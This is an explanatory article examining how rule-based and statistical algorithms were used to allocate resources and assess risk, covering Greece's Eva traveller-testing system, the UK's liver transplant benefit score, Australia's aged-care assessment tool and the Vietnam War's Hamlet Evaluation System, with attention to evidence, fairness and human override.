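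Authorities kept the form data for 23 days after arrival. The researchers had no access to personal data, and the program received only pseudonymised or aggregated records. Their paper describes the data as collected with consent. In *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Kritikos (2020) questioned how a compulsory form could meet the requirements for informed consent. The researchers' paper also cites a firmer legal basis, which lets authorities process data for a task in the public interest. Kritikos called for algorithmic impact assessments and warned that errors could stigmatise people. Nobody seems to have made a formal data protection complaint about Eva.

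On 9 November 2020 a Greek union of computing professionals published ten questions about Eva and access to detailed health data. In a press release five days later, Ένωση Πληροφορικών Ελλάδας's *SARS-CoV-2* (2020), the union printed the research team's reply but said that questions remained.

In December two opposition members of parliament pressed the government on the same subject. Deputy minister Nikos Hardalias explained how the algorithm worked and published the scientists' CVs. According to News4Health, he also denied that tourism had caused the autumn wave and said community spread began between 11 September and 6 October. Eva was running throughout that period, and at least two-thirds of travellers entered without a test. The evaluation did not trace infections inside Greece, so it cannot show whether tourism caused the wave.

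AlgorithmWatch's *Tracing The Tracers* (2021) concluded that governments had too often adopted automated systems during the pandemic with almost no transparency and no evidence that they worked. Eva's designers published their method, code and results, but only after the season in which the system was used to select travellers for testing.

### Use after 2020

Greece used Eva again in 2021. The tourism ministry told the Hellenic Parliament that its measures for that year included random border checks based on Eva, this time with rapid tests, which give results without the long wait for a laboratory.

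By June 2022, Canada and several European countries had approached the team to express interest in the system, according to Scheimer, but this did not mean they would adopt it. Each country would have to adapt the algorithm to its own privacy and immigration policies. Running the program itself cost between $17 and $25 a day in Greece.

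## Allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom ranks most adults who need a new liver by how much longer they are predicted to live with a transplant than without one. Greece could correct a poor estimate by testing more travellers the next day, but a transplant service cannot check its predictions in this way, because once a patient has received a liver, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it.

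NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced this ranking on 20 March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. Before then, each liver went to the transplant centre whose zone included the donor's hospital. Doctors there chose the recipient, so a sicker patient at another centre could miss out. NHS England (2017) describes a national policy of favouring patients with higher scores on UKELD, a formula that estimates the severity of liver disease from a few blood tests. UKELD measured how badly someone needed a liver but not how long they were likely to live after receiving one.

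### Which livers the score allocates

The national ranking applies to livers from donors whom doctors have declared dead using brain-stem tests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the order of offers. Patients likely to die within days come first, followed by several small groups, such as people who need a liver and another organ. After that, a random draw sends nine livers in ten, on average, to the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, where the Transplant Benefit Score decides the order. The remaining livers go to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, starting with whoever has waited longest. The transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond to an offer for a named patient, and its surgeons can decline an unsuitable liver.

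Livers from donors who die when their heart stops are not allocated through the national ranking. They still go to the local centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. According to the policy, such a liver is about twice as likely to fail as usual.

The score therefore determines who receives the liver in only some transplants. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. In 2,389 of them, just over a third, the patient received the liver through the score.

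### What a five-year window leaves out

The score is the number of years a patient can expect to live in the next five with the liver on offer, minus the number he or she can expect without a transplant:

score = ∫₀⁵ *A*(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *B*(*t*) d*t*.

*A*(*t*) is the predicted chance of being alive *t* years after the transplant, and *B*(*t*) is the predicted chance of being alive after *t* years without one. Each integral adds up these chances over the five years. For example, if a patient's chance of being alive falls steadily from 100 to 60 per cent, it averages 80 per cent, so the patient can expect to live for 4.0 of the five years.

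Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant fitted the formulas for both predictions to past patients' records. The policy lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease, blood test results, kidney support and fluid in the abdomen. For patients with cancer, these facts also include the number and size of tumours. A patient's score changes from one donor to the next because another six facts describe the donor or the match, such as the donor's age, cause of death and diabetes, and whether the blood groups are compatible.

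The table gives an invented example of two patients competing for the same liver. The figures are expected years of life.

| Period counted | Aged 25, with transplant | Aged 25, without | Gain | Aged 65, with transplant | Aged 65, without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Next 10 years | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Lifetime | 35 | 10 | 25 | 12 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

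The older patient gets the liver because the score counts only the first row of the table. Over a lifetime, the younger patient would gain more than twice as much. This order results from the objective, so it would be the same even if every prediction in the table were perfectly calibrated. A ten-year window would not reverse the order in this example either.

The designers chose a five-year window because they had no data for a longer period. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this window also makes the score measure mainly need, as UKELD did. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect about 4.5 of the five years with a new liver. If expected survival with a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, the ranking depends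 almost entirely on expected survival without one, although predicting survival after the transplant was supposed to be the main reason for the change from UKELD.

There is a reasonable case for putting the older patient first, since this may save both patients if the 65-year-old will probably die within two years and the 25-year-old will probably live until another liver arrives. But the score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all. It does not include when the next suitable liver is likely to come, or what the younger patient loses by waiting.

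### Why the health service chose benefit

In November 2013 a temporary working group began comparing ways to offer livers. It had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped to consult patients in 2025, describes the three objectives the health service had considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest people first. This is easy to understand, and most other national schemes work this way, but some of the sickest patients do not live long after surgery. Ranking by utility gives livers to those who will live longest with them. More of the sickest patients would die waiting, and doctors find it hard to predict survival after a transplant. Ranking by benefit is a compromise, intended to find people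 who are likely both to die without a transplant and to do well with one.

The statisticians tested the three objectives by simulation before the health service adopted one. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used past registrations to work out who would have received each liver under each rule. They compared deaths on the waiting list and total years of life, and judged the benefit score best. The simulation had to estimate how long patients would have lived under allocations that never happened. If those estimates are wrong for some group of patients, the comparison may be wrong too.

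### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues also report that, in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001) and patients survived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005). Survival after a transplant did not get worse. These results support the health service's claim that the scheme worked as intended.

Results over a longer period are less favourable. NHS Blood and Transplant compared people who joined the waiting list before and after the change, counting how many died or became too ill to stay on it.

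| | Before the scheme | Since March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Died or left the list through worsening illness within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| The same within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest yearly figure. In the best year, patients did much better than before, but in at least one year they did slightly worse. Covid-19 disrupted transplants during this period, so a bad year does not prove that the score had stopped working. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

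None of these figures isolates the effect of the score, because the health service began sharing livers nationally on the day it introduced the score. Some of the early improvement may have come from sending livers to regions with sicker patients, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest. To separate the two effects, the health service could have shared livers nationally but ranked patients by UKELD for a random subset of offers.

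### Patients with cancer

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, *Lancet*, March 2023) found that if two patients were identical except that one had liver cancer, the formula predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Longer predicted survival on the list means a lower score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score.

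Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the statisticians had fitted separate formulas to patients with and without cancer, and those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each formula could look sensible to someone who read only its weights. The fault appeared when researchers entered the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without. The health service could have run this test before launch without any new data.

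Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), a group of transplant surgeons and liver specialists, defended the scheme in the same journal. In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, they pointed to the fall in deaths on the waiting list. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the group also argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant, because the cancer returns. This could justify ranking some patients lower, but not using a formula that treats cancer itself as lengthening life. Prasad also wrote that transplantation "remains a zero-sum game", in which any change that helps one patient harms another. That is true of any allocation rule while livers are scarce, so it is a reason to test changes carefully but no particular reason to keep the existing rule.

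### Younger patients

Patients and doctors had raised the problem of age long before the press did. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned in the official consultation that a five-year cap would understate what younger people gained, and that a long wait could deprive them of a career or a family. In 2019 a paper on living donors, written for NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group, listed young adults among those the scheme might disadvantage.

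The *Financial Times* brought the issue to wider attention in November 2023. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that no patient under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. Trivedi said patients found this especially unfair because younger people were often born with their disease, while older patients more often had illness related to drinking or other habits.

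NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it was wrong to say nobody under 40 could receive a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 in that age group had received livers by other routes. These figures disprove the claim, but they do not show whether younger patients had an equal chance, because NHS Blood and Transplant did not say how many were waiting, how ill they were or how many died.

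Attia and colleagues addressed this more directly in a 2024 modelling study. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes the study's main result. Predicted benefit was higher for some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. This is strong evidence about how the formula treats age, but it does not measure how long anyone waited.

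Data on actual allocations also show that livers moved from younger to older recipients after 2018. The ages of people who received livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly between periods, while the median age of those joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. However, death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups. The shift is therefore defensible if the goal is to give every patient a similar chance of surviving the wait, but hard to accept if the goal is for each liver to add as many years of life as possible.

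Risk of death also misses much of how waiting affects patients' lives. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. One patient in the joint response waited more than three years for a liver, was too ill to work by the second year, and received the transplant at 39. The seven organisations wanted the ranking to include quality of life, although they accepted that it is difficult to compare across diseases.

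Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting data over longer periods, or limiting how far the age mix of recipients may depart from one that society considers fair. Removing age from the formula would be simpler, but they think this is a poor remedy because the short window would remain. Choosing among these options is partly a moral decision.

### Who decides, and how a patient can object

The Liver Advisory Group recommends the allocation rules, and the medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant take the final decision. The agency's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote to each transplant centre and one to a representative for children, so clinicians chose the objective. Patient organisations met the group's chair in a separate forum. Manas (2025) reports in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by December 2025 the agency had recruited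 patients to its advisory groups and made their attendance a condition for a valid meeting.

Patients learned of the new ranking by letter in 2018, but some who joined the list later did not know about it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, told the *Financial Times* that she had discovered the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She later found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how age affected the score. She also learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal. A national panel considers appeals from people who do not meet the criteria for joining the list, but it does not review anyone's place on the list.

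Doctors have some discretion outside the score because they choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft of the official review in September 2025, calls this "a lifeline" for some patients whom the score disadvantages. But patients who depend on this route must accept a liver that is more likely to fail.

A patient can also ask whether the centre's records are up to date. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission*, the ranking uses the most recent test results the centre has sent, so the score may be too low if the patient has become sicker since then.

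### What has changed since 2018

On 4 October 2022 the agency re-estimated the weights and survival curves behind the score, partly to correct the problem with cancer. In April 2025 the seven patient organisations were still asking whether this had worked. On 23 May 2023 the agency also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Its monitoring committee had discussed the matter and overruled the fitted formula, even though the statisticians had found that hospital status helped to predict survival.

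When the agency updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. Staff removed the change eight days later.

None of these revisions changed the five-year window. The agency began a formal review of the scheme and surveyed patients in 2025. PSC Support's response describes the draft recommendations, which would replace the benefit score with a simpler one based on need. The new score would include quality of life and other measures besides UKELD, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would get an appeals process and a calculator to check their own scores. The draft also acknowledged that the agency had failed to carry out some agreed changes for more than five years.

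In December 2025 Manas announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who wrote the *Lancet* paper on cancer, would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score. By late 2026 the agency did not appear to have published a replacement formula, a start date or a test of how a new score would rank patients.

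## Deciding home-care funding for older Australians

To assess an older Australian for home care, a trained assessor, typically from nursing or another health profession, interviews the person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A computer program then sets the level of government funding. Since 1 November 2025, an assessor who thinks the level is too low has had no power to raise it, just as British doctors cannot change a patient's place in the liver ranking.

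A programme called Support at Home pays for home services for older Australians, such as housework, personal care, nursing and physiotherapy. *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide from the care provider Trilogy Care, lists annual budgets from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8.

### From an interview to a budget

The assessor visits or phones the older person and asks about mobility, memory, daily tasks and wider circumstances. The tool includes 11 previously validated clinical questionnaires, and the assessor uses those relevant to the person's condition.

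One algorithm then uses the answers to set the funding level, and another uses them to set a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. The wait can matter as much as the funding level. The public petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* cites an investigation by the television programme Four Corners, which found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already agreed they needed. Those deaths occurred before Support at Home began, so they are not evidence against its priority rules.

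Formally, an official called an "assessment delegate" approves a person's access to services and decides the funding level. An internal email from October 2025 explains this arrangement in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom of information law. But the email also explains that the Aged Care Act requires the delegate to follow the criteria and methods in rules made under the Act, which for Support at Home means using the algorithm. The algorithm is therefore no longer decision support, because it gives the delegate a result that he or she is legally responsible for but cannot change.

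### A model made of written rules

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the IAT as a "rules-based algorithm". According to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, the department says the tool is a process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence. The department used data from past assessments to develop and revise the rules, but the program does not learn from new cases. The same answers produce the same level until officials change the rules.

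According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, the tool converts the answers into scores, then applies rules that sort people into the eight levels. An invented example shows how one point can change a person's funding. Suppose the rules give up to 10 points each for difficulty with walking, memory, washing and housework, and put people with 16 to 20 points at level 3 and people with 21 to 25 at level 4. A woman gets 7 points for walking, 2 for memory, 6 for washing and 5 for housework. Her total of 20 puts her at level 3, so she receives $21,966 a year. If the assessor had given her 8 points for walking, she would have reached level 4 and received $29,696, which is $7,730 more.

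Now suppose her husband, who helps her out of bed every morning, is about to go into hospital. If no rule awards points for this, the assessor can record it but her level stays the same. An assessor with an override could move her to level 4. Officials could instead add a rule about carers in poor health, but they cannot foresee every circumstance that matters.

The real tool has many more inputs, and for months the public could not examine how it combined them. Open Forum reported that the department had released neither the technical specifications nor the names of the team that designed the classification, despite requests. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed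 the release but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Reproducibility is a sensible test of openness, and an older person's family should be able to recalculate a funding level on paper, as an American defence lawyer can with a client's Public Safety Assessment.

### How assessors lost the override

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to end overrides dates from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* attributes the decision to Anthony Albanese's government. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, when Support at Home and the new Aged Care Act began.

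The software kept its override function, but a new edition of the assessors' manual restricted its use. Assessors may use it to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a permanent place in a care home for someone who will not also receive continuing support at home. They may not use it to change a continuing home-support level; the department's example is a move from level 3 to level 4.

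In its talking points from that time, the department justified the change as a way to achieve "consistent and equitable outcomes". There is a good argument for this, because two assessors may judge the same person differently and some families press their case harder than others. The department has also pointed out that funds are limited. Raising 10,000 people from level 3 to level 4 would cost $77.3 million a year, enough to fund about 3,500 more people at level 3. A generous assessor may therefore help one person but keep another waiting longer.

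However, the algorithm guarantees consistency only after the assessor has entered the answers. If one assessor gives the woman in the example 7 points for walking and another gives her 8, the two assessments still produce different budgets. The formula can also repeat the same error across many cases. If it gives too little weight to memory loss, it will underfund everyone with dementia, and no assessor can correct this in a single case.

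The department could have limited discretion without abolishing it, for instance by requiring written reasons, a second signature or a cap on the total cost of overrides. Most judges in the American bail research did worse when they overrode the algorithm, so discretion does not always improve decisions. The department could follow people whose results were overridden before November 2025 to check whether its assessors also did worse. Without overrides, it has less information about where the rules go wrong, because it no longer sees when an experienced assessor disagrees with the model.

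### What the department tested

The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defended the tool's accuracy and consistency in parliament in February 2026, after the independent MP Monique Ryan asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the classification algorithm.

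The 2023 trial had a limited purpose. For three months from April, assessors tried out the questionnaire on older people and recorded 22,002 assessments. The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the data were good enough for building a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the models built from the data, and it left out of scope whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's money, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

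Taylor Fry also found gaps in the trial data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. The firm thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them. Very few people took the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about people with these conditions than its total number of participants suggests.

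The 200,000 later assessments are better evidence of how the tool worked in ordinary use, but they came after the government had decided to end overrides, so they could not have informed that decision. The Ombudsman also objected that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Aged Care Guide, a website for people looking for care, reports that a Senate hearing revealed the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Rintoul reports that officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final version. Both reports would be consistent with the department's figures if the 2023 trial tested the questions but nobody trialled the final rules.

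Critics also doubt that the questionnaires are accurate enough when combined. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 has an error rate and that these errors compound. If all 11 were used on one person and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 43 per cent. That figure overstates the danger, because assessors use only the relevant questionnaires, many errors would be too small to change the level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them.

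The department could carry out two such tests. First, experienced assessors could choose a funding level for a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result, and researchers could compare their choices with the algorithm's. Taylor Fry's review indicates that the 2023 trial recorded the services assessors recommended, so part of the data may already exist. This test would show whether the algorithm assigns lower levels than assessors would, as critics suspect, but assessors can also be wrong. Second, researchers could compare how many people just below and just above a cut-off later entered hospital or a care home. The two groups should be nearly alike except in their funding, especially now that assessors cannot move people between levels.

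### Complaints and requests for review

Mark Aitken, a registered nurse for 39 years, quit an assessment job in regional Victoria after four months of using the tool. In a news report reposted by Glasswings as *Algorithm-based tool for home support funding is cruel and inhumane* (2026), Aitken said that even a manager with 25 years of experience in aged care assessment could not use the override, and that nobody could say "The algorithm has it wrong".

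The petitioner describes a partner with a brain tumour who needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was at level 3 of 4 under the old programme, and the algorithm assigned level 3 of 8 under the new one. The petition says this pays for only a fraction of the earlier support, and that the couple will have to give up the physiotherapy. Such accounts show how a low result can affect someone, but not how common low results are.

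Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests for a formal review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The new programme and the publicity around it may explain part of the increase. Some of it probably also comes from disputes that an assessor could once have settled with an override.

Among the outcomes that Aged Care Guide lists, reviewers changed or set aside the decision in 132 cases and upheld it in 92, so they changed 59 per cent of these 224 decisions. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. This high proportion of changed decisions is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. But many frail people with a wrong result will never ask, and even 989 requests would be only about 0.5 per cent of a year's assessments at the 2024–25 rate.

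If the reviewer must apply the same rules, a review can correct a wrong answer, such as how far someone can walk, but it may not help a person whose answers were all correct and whose circumstances the rules ignore.

The department has since let assessors edit an assessment after the interview. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who calls this inefficient and says it avoids deeper questions about the tool. Editing is useful for correcting mistakes. But assessors who can change the answers and not the result may be tempted to adjust the answers until the level looks right. This would bring back their discretion, but out of sight, and would make the records less reliable for later revisions of the rules.

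### Robodebt and its lessons

Many critics compare the IAT to Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which the government wrongly accused people of owing money to the welfare system. Between 2015 and 2019, a program spread people's yearly earnings, as reported to the tax office, evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the average with what they had told the benefits agency. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost the job would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported no income. The agency then asked people to disprove the supposed debt, often years later. The method had no legal basis, and the government eventually agreed to refund or cancel more than $1.7 billion claimed from over 400,000 people. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, recommended that people affected by automated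 decisions should get a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms, and that a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, compared the IAT to Robodebt because clinical assessors cannot depart from the algorithm even when they disagree with it. Both systems apply simple rules on a large scale and leave individuals to find mistakes. But Robodebt was unlawful, whereas the Aged Care Act and its rules authorise the IAT. A payslip could also prove a Robodebt calculation wrong, while the right amount of home care is partly a matter of judgement.

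### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it and called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October.

According to EconoTimes, the report concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. It raised concerns that assessors could not change results they considered clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". This phrase usually refers to machine learning models too complicated for people to follow. But the IAT consists of written rules, so the department could end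 most of the secrecy by publishing them in a usable form.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations. The department could meet much of the first by itself, by giving clearer explanations and publishing the rules in full. The second requires an auditor with authority over automated decisions, which a department cannot credibly provide for its own system.

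The findings concern fairness, openness and the lack of a remedy. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received a wrong one, so the findings do not show whether the IAT makes more or fewer mistakes than assessors did.

### Competing plans to restore human judgement

Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight to return. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the override. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. According to the petition, the Senate passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

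The Ombudsman recommended a change in the law as well, and the government has its own, narrower plan.

| | When a result could be changed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | The assessor's clinical judgement indicates that it is inaccurate | Passed by the Senate and blocked in the House, according to the petition |
| The Ombudsman's recommendation | It is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | "Noted" by the department |
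| The government's review route | Exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

The three proposals would treat the woman whose husband is going into hospital differently. Under the Ombudsman's recommendation, a delegate could give her a higher level because the standard result is not in her best interests. The bill might not help her if the tool had measured her own condition accurately. The government's route would help only if officials accepted her situation as exceptional, which they might not, since a carer's illness is common in old age. A narrow route would limit spending, but it would not correct a rule that underfunds thousands of people in ordinary circumstances.

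In an interim report in November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, says the committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays in care and pushes older people into hospital. The Australian National Audit Office reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the override ended, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. The tool had not yet produced a result for these people, so scoring cannot be the direct cause of all the delays. An override could help someone given the wrong level or priority, but it would not shorten the queue for an assessment.

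The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities. Its report is due to be published and presented to parliament in the first half of 2027. If the exceptional-circumstances route opens in January as planned, the government will have decided who can use it before the review reports on the tool's rules.

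## Scoring villages and choosing air strikes in the Vietnam War

Like the Australian home-care tool, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) used written rules to turn a questionnaire into a grade. The US military and the South Vietnamese government ran it from 1967 to 1973 to measure the security of hamlets, the small settlements that make up a Vietnamese village. They were fighting the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency whose part-time fighters lived among the villagers. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had used operations research as a car executive and wanted figures on the war's progress. Air force planners also used the grades when they chose where to bomb.

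### From personal ratings to a questionnaire

In the first version, an American adviser in each district gave every hamlet a letter from A to E, based on personal judgement. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes two studies from 1968 which showed that these ratings did not always match actual conditions. The military then hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective system, tested it in the second half of 1969 and adopted it in January 1970.

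Advisers now reported facts, and a computer in Saigon did all the scoring. The military's manual, part of the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) Basic Master File, 1969*, lists the questions, such as whether armed enemy forces had entered the hamlet that month, whether its chief stayed there at night, and whether any household owned a television. There were 139 questions in 1970 and 165 from 1971. Advisers answered 25 of the 165 every month and updated the rest every quarter. They visited hamlets with the South Vietnamese district chief and relied on local officials and soldiers for places they could not reach. A hamlet under the enemy's physical control received a V, for Viet Cong, instead of a score.

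### How the answers became a grade

The program grouped the scored questions into 19 topics, such as enemy military presence, law enforcement and education. It scored each topic using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence. It began by assuming that a hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). For every possible answer, the designers had specified how common that answer would be in each class. The program then applied this formula to one answer after another:

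new probability of a class = old probability × chance of the answer in that class ÷ total of these products for all five classes.

In the following invented example, the adviser first reports that armed insurgents entered the hamlet sporadically, then that they did not attack its security forces.

| Class | Starting probability | Chance of answering "sporadically" | Probability after first answer | Chance of answering "no attacks" | Probability after second answer |
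|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 30% | 60% | 39% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| E | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The program gave 5 points for A, 4 for B, and so on down to 1 for E, then averaged the points, weighted by the probabilities. After the first answer the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2, or a D. The second answer raises it to 2.65, which rounds to 3, or a C. The program then combined the rounded topic scores two or three at a time until it had one letter for the hamlet. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down.

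The designers surveyed military officers in the field to estimate the chances of each answer. Their estimates varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The formula treats each answer as separate evidence, so the program could count a single raid three times if it led to three bad answers.

In January 1971 the military changed how the topics were combined, so that political conditions counted as much as military ones. The scoring within each topic stayed the same, but a hamlet's letter could change even if nothing in the hamlet had.

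### Monthly reports and planned air strikes

Advisers' forms reached Saigon by the 5th of each month. From about the 15th, the military sent reports to US military and government agencies, South Vietnamese agencies and allied forces. Mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington processed the data. By 1970 American officials believed that 93 per cent of South Vietnam's rural population lived in "relatively secure" villages.

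More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. Regional commanders planned most of these in advance, from a fixed quota of flights. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to assign a flight, but the military simplified this procedure as the air war grew. Declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security as one of the factors planners considered, along with enemy movements, the position and safety of friendly troops, and the aims for the region. The security grade therefore helped planners decide, but no known rule required a strike on a hamlet with a low grade. Much of the targeting information is still classified, so outsiders cannot determine how much the grade influenced a particular strike.

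Villagers had little protection against a mistake. The military classified the advisers' forms, so residents could not see or dispute an answer that lowered their grade. Before attacking a village they believed was helping the Viet Cong, American forces were supposed to get a South Vietnamese official's approval "whenever possible". The historian Nick Turse cites evidence that these officials often gave blanket approval for a whole area. Aircraft dropped warning leaflets, but the wind could carry them many kilometres, and villagers often could not tell whether a warning was meant for them.

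### How far the grades could be trusted

According to the manual, the military checked the data by sending teams of investigators to hamlets to answer the questions independently and compare their answers with the adviser's. The computer also listed contradictions, such as a hamlet with adequate security patrols but frequent terrorism. An adviser's superior in the province could comment on the answers but not alter them.

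RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation the items shared. This clear pattern does not prove that the ratings were accurate, because an adviser who answered every item from one general impression of a hamlet would also produce one.

The advisers' workload was a serious weakness. One district in a sample report had 11 villages and 77 hamlets, so under the 1971 rules its adviser would have had to give 1,661 answers every month and another 5,434 every quarter. The quarterly form came with the previous answers printed on it, and the adviser only had to enter changes, which made it easy to leave an outdated answer in place.

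David Donovan, who saw the data being collected during a tour of duty, wrote in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers rushed the job or left it to subordinates, and that they inflated their answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste and delegation were probably common but doubt that the inflation was widespread, because scores tended to fall between 1970 and the American withdrawal. The decline is good evidence against the claim that reports kept improving regardless of events, but the reports could still have been too favourable throughout.

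The historian Gregory Daddis instead faults the military for relying too much on summary statistics and not asking what they implied about whether its policies worked. He thinks the people who collected the data made enough effort.

### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

Generals and officials disagreed about what bombing would achieve. General William Westmoreland expected heavy firepower to reduce the insurgents' numbers and break their morale. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued that reprisals would deter future guerrilla wars by making them more damaging to those who waged them. Sceptics feared that bombs would hit civilians and that survivors would join the insurgents.

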